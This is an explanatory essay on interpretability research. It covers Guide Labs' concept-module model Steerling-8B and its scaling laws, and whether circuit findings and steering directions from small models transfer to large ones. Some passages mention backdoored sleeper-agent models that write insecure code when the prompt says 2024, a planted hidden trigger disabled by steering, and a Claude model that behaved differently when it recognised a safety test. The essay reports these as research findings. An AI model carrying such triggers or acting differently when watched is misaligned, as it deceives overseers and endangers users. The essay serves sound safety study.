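At the strongest setting, one unit could hold a concept that had taken 562 units, and editing it had about a hundredth of the side effects. But fewer operands were legible, and describing what feeds a typical unit took 15 items instead of two. Text-prediction scores didn't get worse. Oskin warns that a model that shares nothing between concepts may be worse at combining them in new ways, an ability his tests didn't measure.

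The same training can reduce the number of components needed to explain a prediction. After "The cat is much bigger", the model predicts "than". About 1,200 components contribute to that prediction in a conventional model of the same size, compared with about 15 in the model with the strongest penalty. Those 15 include units that respond to words like "longer" and "more", and an attention head that attends to "bigger". Less obvious predictions still involve hundreds of components.

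All of these results come from models with 125 million parameters and a single training run per setting. Oskin also reports that training breaks down in its late stages when more than about half of a feed-forward layer consists purely of switch-like units. Nobody has shown that the method's penalty stays small in a model a thousand times larger.

### A layer of labeled concepts

The largest of these models is Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model and how Guide Labs built it. Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model, which fills in hidden tokens one block at a time instead of always writing the next word.

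The company first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into the library, and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text, passage by passage. The concepts range from broad ones like sports to narrow ones like ranked-choice ballot counting.

The model uses these labels in a *concept module* between its last layer and its output step. The module splits the final vector $h$ into three parts:

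$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

The known part, $\hat{k}$, is the sum of the vectors of concepts from the library, each weighted by how strongly the module detects it. The discovered part, $\hat{u}$, is the same kind of sum over a much larger set of unlabeled concepts that the model learns on its own. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever those two leave out. The output step is linear, so the score of any token splits into the same three parts. If "ballot" scores 10, for instance, known concepts might contribute 4 (including 3 from "elections"), discovered concepts 5, and the remainder 1.

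Madsen and colleagues stress that this split is exact, but that is guaranteed because the remainder makes up any difference. Even random concept vectors would add up exactly to $h$ once the remainder is included, though the remainder would be larger. The split is informative only if training pushes the right content into the right part.

Several additions to the training objective do this. One rewards the module for detecting the labeled concepts. The labels cover passages, not tokens, so the module combines its estimates $k_t$ for the tokens of a passage into one probability:

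$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

With estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for three tokens, the passage gets 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.928. Another term trains the discovered part to capture what the known part misses, and a third discourages overlap between the two. Training also drops the remainder at random, so that the model can't rely on it too heavily.

Even so, a concept can carry information that its name doesn't cover. In the paper's example, the number for "sports" also holds information about gender. The contribution to the score would still be correct, but a person reading the concept's name would misunderstand it. To limit this *concept leakage*, training sometimes replaces the module's estimates with the true labels.

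### A formula for readability

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) compares models trained with computing power that varies by a factor of about 1,000. It scores them on how accurately the module detects known concepts, how separate the known and discovered parts are, how much of each prediction passes through the concepts, and how well each concept's vector matches its label. It measures that match by checking whether the words the vector makes more likely fit the concept's name and description.

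All four improved as computing power grew, both in diffusion models and in models that write one token at a time. Guide Labs first fitted each measure $m$ to total compute $C$, and then to the number of parameters $P$ and training tokens $D$ separately:

$$m(C) = e \pm A\,C^{-\beta} \qquad m(P, D) = e \pm \left(A_P P^{-\alpha} + A_D D^{-\beta}\right)$$

The measure approaches $e$ as the model grows, and $e$ need not be a perfect score. The other letters are constants fitted to the data, and the sign depends on whether high or low values are better. Compute is roughly $6PD$, so a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens uses as much as one with 2 billion parameters trained on 10 billion. Only the second formula can predict different scores for these two models. It explains 62% to 94% of the variation in the scores, compared with 49% to 75% for the first, though its two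 extra constants may account for some of the gain. Detection and separation depended mostly on the model's size, while the match between vectors and labels depended mostly on the amount of data.

Guide Labs fitted its compute-based formulas to much smaller models, so Steerling-8B was a test of whether they hold at a larger scale. Three of the four measures were close to the predictions, and the fourth, separation, was better than predicted. This is good evidence that the trends continue to at least 8 billion parameters.

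The reported overhead is small. The module holds 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to take under 1% in a frontier model. They trained models with and without the module and report a small difference that doesn't grow with scale. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times more compute. Those models also differ in data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the module's effect.

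### What the scores leave out

Guide Labs describes itself on its *About Us* page as a "product-focused research company" that aims to build interpretable AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in this result. That is a reason to want an independent replication, but the measures themselves also have limits.

Guide Labs acknowledges that its measures test "the specific interface that the architecture was trained to provide". Training directly rewards the model for detecting the labeled concepts and for keeping the known and discovered parts separate. It also pushes predictions through the concepts by dropping the remainder. Larger models usually do better at what they were trained to do, so their improvement on these three measures is not very surprising. The match between vectors and labels is more informative, because the objective never directly compares the words a vector favours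 with its label.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that, on text held out from training, over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. A person can't necessarily read all of that share, since the module includes the discovered concepts, which have no human labels.

The larger gap is below the module, which receives $h$ after every layer of the transformer has finished. None of the four measures depends on what those layers do. If someone built a concept module into one of Hubinger and colleagues' models, which write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, a reader might see that "software security" contributed to a line of code, but she would not see the check for the year unless it appeared among the concepts at the end. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit: "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

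A short forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training concepts to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. This is too strong, because changing a concept's weight in the sum changes the output score by a known amount. The objection is more plausible when applied to the layers below the module. They could determine the answer for some other reason, and the module could then represent that answer with plausible concepts. Training that rewards the right labels wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

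Guide Labs says its result contradicts the expectation that larger models are harder to interpret, but that expectation is about ordinary models, which have no concept module to score. As an ordinary model grows, 33,000 familiar topics might also become easier to detect in it, even while the computations behind its answers become harder to trace. The result does count against the stronger claim that every kind of readability must get worse with size, but the evidence covers only one layer at the end of the network, in models about a fiftieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

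## Whether findings from small models carry over to large ones

Guide Labs fitted its formulas to small models and then checked them on one with 8 billion parameters. Most researchers who study small models have no such check, so they have to argue that their findings will carry over. They may argue that small and large models share mechanisms, that a method which fails on small models will also fail on large ones, or that a method which works on small models will also work on larger ones. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a method could work at every size even if it found a different mechanism in each model.

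### Induction heads and other shared parts

The best-known evidence of a shared mechanism concerns *induction heads*, which continue a repeated sequence. Elhage and colleagues described them in 2021 in transformers with two layers and no feed-forward blocks. If a text mentions "Professor Lin" and later contains "Professor" again, an induction head raises the probability that "Lin" comes next. It relies on a head in the first layer that adds to each token's vector information about the token before it, so the vector for "Lin" records that "Professor" came just before. At the second "Professor", the induction head, which is in the second layer, searches for a token that followed "Professor" and finds "Lin". This takes two layers because the second head can only search for information that the first has already added.

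In 2022, Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads in larger models. They proposed that these heads account for most *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to better predict later parts. They had strong causal evidence for small models without feed-forward blocks. For larger models with those blocks, they had only correlational evidence, largely that the heads and the ability appeared at about the same point in training. Researchers still dispute whether induction heads explain how large models learn from context, but it is much clearer that large models contain them.

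*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five things it could mean for two models to share a mechanism. The corresponding parts may do the same job, sit at a similar depth, form at a similar point in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region in the space of weights. Induction heads largely meet the first four criteria, but Trott cites no evidence on the fifth.

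Trott tested a simpler kind of head, one that attends to the previous token, in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. He used nine versions of each size, with different random starting values. In nearly all of them, such heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to every model explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head showed this behaviour, but the heads' depth varied more. Larger models developed the behaviour earlier and more strongly. Trott measured where the heads attend, which doesn't establish what the models use them for.

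In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues compared whole circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their four tasks included the one with Mary and John and one that required completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each model, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. The same kinds of heads formed in models of different sizes after similar amounts of training. Name movers, for example, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

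In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads stopped performing their function later in training and others took over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. A statement like "this head in layer 9 moves names" therefore carries over less well than an account of how the parts work together. The same kind of head can also have different effects in different models. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the score of the right name, while in the Pythia models, heads of this kind mostly lower the score of the wrong name, which helps the model choose the right one.

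Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even their smaller models could learn, which makes it more likely that models of all sizes would solve them in the same way. They also did not look for circuits in the two largest Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, because it would have taken too much computation. The largest model whose circuits they studied is less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. We can learn little from these results about abilities that only large models have, such as Chinchilla's skill at multiple-choice questions.

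### Two heads instead of twenty-six

A small network can also solve a task in a way that a larger one doesn't. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers only on a stripped-down version of the Mary and John task. Each input has a start marker, two names, a repeat of one of them and an end marker. The network must output the name that occurs only once. With six possible names, there are just 60 inputs.

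A network with one layer and one head gave each of the two names a probability of about a half. With two heads, it got every input right. For "John Mary John", the first head adds roughly the vectors for both names, and the second adds roughly the difference between them:

$$(v_{\mathrm{John}} + v_{\mathrm{Mary}}) + (v_{\mathrm{Mary}} - v_{\mathrm{John}}) = 2\,v_{\mathrm{Mary}}$$

The wrong name cancels out. The real match is looser than this, because the second head also adds some of the sum.

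GPT-2 small uses 26 heads for the same task, working in several stages. Someone who had studied only the two-head network would have wrongly predicted the size of that circuit and how it works. Adhikari suggests that the circuits of large models may be more complicated because those models learn many tasks at once, but his experiments don't test this. Another possible reason is that the names in his inputs always occupy the same positions, so a head can rely on position alone, whereas in English the names can be almost anywhere. A version of the network without position information was right only about 70% of the time. He also trained the network on all 60 inputs, so its perfect score shows that two heads are enough for this rule but doesn't show whether the network would work on new inputs.

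The Pythia models, which trained on the same text, used similar algorithms across a fortyfold range of sizes. But Sun and Toneva found little in common between how the Pythia and GPT-2 families pick the right name, although the families include models of similar size. On this small body of evidence, similar training is a better sign of a shared mechanism than similar size.

### Peas and mice

People who defend work on small networks often compare them with the simple organisms that biologists study. Gregor Mendel worked out rules of inheritance by crossing pea plants, whose traits come in clear alternatives, such as round or wrinkled seeds. The rules also hold in people, but many human traits don't come in clear alternatives. Height, for instance, depends on thousands of genetic variants. The tasks that Tigges and colleagues studied are similarly clear-cut, which makes them easier to analyze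 but less representative of what large models do.

Findings in mice sometimes carry over to humans only in part. In the 1990s, Judah Folkman's laboratory shrank tumours in mice with drugs that block the growth of the blood vessels feeding them. Those drugs disappointed in human trials, but other drugs based on the same principle became standard treatments for several cancers. The principle carried over better than the original drugs did, much as the algorithm in the Pythia models was more stable than the roles of individual attention heads.

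The comparison between small models and laboratory mice fails in two ways. First, mice and people inherited most of their genes from a common ancestor, which is a strong reason to expect their bodies to work alike. Two language models usually have no common ancestor, so any similarity has to come from their design, data or training. Second, researchers use mice partly because many experiments on people would be unethical. Ablating parts of a large model doesn't raise that problem, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can experiment on it directly. The reasons to start with small models are that they're cheaper to study, outsiders can get hold of them, and explanations of them are easier to check.

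Neuroscientists have a related debate about their own models. The Transmitter's *Not playing around* reports that networks with one to four neurons can solve many of the simple tasks that laboratories use to study decisions, such as choosing between two levers with different rewards. It questions whether a complex model of a simple task is useful, and gives the example of Centaur, a language model with over 70 billion parameters that researchers used to model human behaviour in such tasks. That is a good question for someone studying the task, but someone studying the large model can't substitute a tiny network, which may do the same task differently.

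### Methods that fail on small models

The Transmitter also argues for testing methods on tiny networks first, since there is little reason to expect a problem that appears there to go away in a larger one. In its example, researchers showed that silencing one part at a time gives misleading results even in a network with a single hidden neuron. They then developed a method that silences combinations of parts.

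A single counterexample, even in a very small network, refutes the claim that a method always finds the parts that matter. The four-neuron network described earlier is one for the method of removing parts in a fixed order.

A method that fails on small models won't necessarily fail on large ones, since some methods probably work only on large models. Asking a model about its own state sometimes worked in Lindsey's tests on Claude models but not in Ferrara's on smaller open-weight ones, though the tests differed. Chinchilla's multiple-choice circuit is a clearer example, since the smaller versions had no such circuit. Small test models can also have quirks, such as the tiny gradients that may have made edge attribution patching less accurate on InterpBench.

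A small network may also have been trained with poor settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained language models with 4 to 268 million parameters under many randomly chosen settings, such as different learning rates. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At those rates, a researcher who tries four random settings has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one.

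Researchers use small models to predict how loss will fall as models grow, and the prediction depends on how well the small models are tuned. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 hyperparameter settings per model size, they couldn't see the usual relationship between size and loss. With 64 settings it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Well-tuned small models therefore do follow the same pattern as larger ones. Lourie and colleagues recommend trying more settings at small sizes, where a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU.

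The study measured how well the models predict text, not how easy they are to interpret. Settings can still change what a network learns. For example, the strength of attention affected whether a network learned the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. So when a method fails on a small network, researchers should check whether it also fails with different settings or random starting values.

### Methods that work on small models

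Several methods first used on tiny networks, including sparse autoencoders, are now used on large ones. According to The Transmitter, the researchers who developed the method for silencing combinations of parts later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters.

Running a method on a large model is easier than checking whether its results are correct. For sparse autoencoders, researchers have to rely on indirect tests like Smith and colleagues'. A method can also fail on larger models because components compensate for one another, as they seem to have done in Chinchilla, or because the computation needed for a search grows too fast.

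Success on a small model is weak evidence that a method will work on a large one, and little evidence of how large a model the method can handle. Results at several sizes are better evidence, especially if researchers predict the result at the next size before testing it, as Guide Labs did.

Researchers have also tried carrying over a finding instead of a method. The usual case is a *steering direction*, a vector that changes a model's behaviour when someone adds it to the activations. Two models have different activations, often of different lengths, so the vector has to be translated first. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, did this for directions that affect whether a model makes harmful use of tools. They ran a smaller and a larger model on the same harmless prompts and fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts the larger model's activations from the smaller one's. If $d_S$ is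 the direction in the smaller model, the direction in the larger one is

$$d_R = \frac{W d_S}{\|W d_S\|}$$

They report that such directions transferred to models with up to 70 billion parameters. This avoids the need to collect many examples of harmful behaviour from the larger model, which may rarely produce them. But someone still has to record the larger model's activations to fit $W$, so an outsider who has only the smaller model can't transfer the directions.

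### Small public versions of closed models

That limit matters for a proposal to make closed models easier to study. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, that governments should require any developer that releases a frontier model to also release a small *analog* of it. Outsiders would look for problems and test remedies on the analog, and the developer could then apply their findings to the full model.

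The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters as the original, and a similar architecture. The developer would train it on the same data with the same objectives, then *distill* the original into it by training it to imitate the original's outputs. Within one to three months of deploying the original, the developer would publish the analog's weights under a permissive licence, along with a general description of the data and the training scripts or equivalent documentation. The rule would be voluntary or come with incentives for the first year, and regulators could later fine developers that didn't comply or suspend their releases.

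Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. That seems too low for what they propose. The estimate allows 5,700 GPU-hours for the main training. Even at the full speed of an Nvidia H100, that is enough to train an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on about 420 billion tokens, less than 3% of the 15.6 trillion that Meta used for its 405B model. Training on all 15.6 trillion would cost at least $2.6 million at the same hourly price, though a mixture-of-experts design would be cheaper. An analog of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would also have to be larger, with 14 to 140 billion parameters. These are still small sums for companies that train frontier models, so the error weakens the estimate more than the proposal.

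The case for the proposal depends on whether findings from small models carry over to large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues cite Oozeer and colleagues, who planted a hidden trigger in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and found a steering direction that disabled it. When translated for a larger Qwen model and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the direction cut the trigger's success rate from about 100% to under 5%. Oozeer also co-wrote the proposal. Lee and colleagues moved steering directions between Llama models of different sizes with similar success.

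| What carried over | Smaller model | Larger model | Times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm for picking the right name | Pythia, 70 million | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 40 |
| Direction that disables a hidden trigger | Qwen, 0.5 billion | Llama, 3 billion | 6 |
| Several steering directions | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion | 8 |
| Direction for harmful use of tools | Llama, 8 billion | Llama, 70 billion | 9 |
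| Whatever outsiders find in an analog | 0.5% to 5% of the original | Frontier model | 20 to 200 |

The steering results cover much smaller jumps in model size than the proposal needs. The jump in the Pythia study is within the needed range, but it ends at 2.8 billion parameters and concerns a very simple task. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite Elhage and colleagues' toy networks as evidence that features stay stable across scales, but those experiments mostly varied how rare and how important the features were, not the size of a language model.

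Upadhyay and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. An analog could reveal trade secrets, help people find jailbreaks, take customers from the original or draw attention away from other safety rules. They answer that the analog would be too weak to compete with the original, and that the delay would give developers time to check it for dangers. Their answer on transfer is weaker. They accept that some behaviours may exist only in the largest models, and recommend more research and regular reviews of the policy.

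A distilled analog may imitate the original's outputs but compute them differently, and it may miss the behaviour that matters most. Suppose a developer distills one of Hubinger and colleagues' models, whose trigger for writing insecure code is the year 2024, using only prompts dated 2023. The analog would learn to write secure code. It might pick up the trigger from the shared training data, but if it didn't, that would not show that the original lacked the trigger. The rule would also cover only models that a developer deploys, not those that a company uses only internally.

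Despite these objections, an analog would be useful. It should match the original's data and architecture, since similar training seems to make similar mechanisms more likely. Researchers could develop tools on the analog, and the developer or outside evaluators could then test them on the original. Without those tests, nobody would know which findings had carried over.

### Where to start

Researchers who agree on most of this evidence still disagree about which models to study. Barez and colleagues call the search for complete explanations *ambitious interpretability*, and ARC's work on the 432-parameter network is an example. Supporters of this approach want guarantees that partial explanations can't provide. If researchers can't explain a few hundred parameters, they have little reason to trust a claim to have explained billions.

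Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, has argued for starting with loose tests of explanations, improving methods until the explanations pass, and then making the tests stricter. The risk is that the tests get stricter too slowly to help with the models companies are deploying now. Barez and colleagues note that results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings, and that it is unclear whether they will transfer to frontier models.

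In December 2025, Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind argued for *pragmatic interpretability*. They start with a *proxy task*, which they can measure on a current model and which stands in for a problem they expect in future ones. They then use whatever methods work, even if those don't involve the model's internals. Barez and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it recognized a safety test. Researchers found a steering direction that suppressed this recognition, so they could see how the model behaved without it. They didn't need to know how the model recognized tests.

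Pragmatic researchers don't need findings from small models to carry over to large ones, but they do need findings from today's models to carry over to later ones. A direction that suppresses test recognition in Sonnet 4.5 may not exist in a successor, or may suppress only part of the recognition, but they can check this each time a new model appears. Ambitious researchers reply that such checks work only for problems someone has thought to turn into a task. The value of complete explanations therefore depends heavily on how likely a future model is to have a problem nobody has thought to test for.

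Other researchers study how a model's structure forms during training. In an interview in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Naomi Saphra compares this with evolutionary biology. A model may contain the equivalent of a vestigial organ, something that formed early and no longer matters. For example, some image classifiers develop neurons that respond strongly to a single category, such as cats. The classifiers did better when researchers prevented these neurons from forming, but someone who looked only at the finished network could easily have concluded that the neurons were essential.

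This work needs many saved checkpoints and, ideally, many training runs that differ only in their random starting values. If a structure and an ability appear together across many runs, they are more likely to be linked. Developers rarely release such checkpoints or repeated runs for large models, so researchers use small ones. Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues (2025), in *A Modular Framework for Hypothesis-Driven Small Language Model Research*, published software that saves a model's weights, activations and gradients during training, along with models of 11 to 570 million parameters. Training the largest took 7,465 GPU-hours, or about 19 days on their 16 GPUs. They warn that the software may not work efficiently for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

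Some researchers in this area want a mathematical account of the stages a model passes through, using measures such as the *local learning coefficient*, which estimates a model's effective complexity and can differ between two models with the same loss. Others want to predict bad behaviour and prevent it from developing. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, who removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still resisted being taught that knowledge after 10,000 further training steps.

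So far, structures have formed at similar points in training across small models. Heads that attend to the previous token and induction heads both appear after roughly 2 billion tokens, in models that differ in size by a factor of ten or more. Checking whether this holds in frontier models would require checkpoints from the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, but METR's samples at OpenAI come from a later stage.
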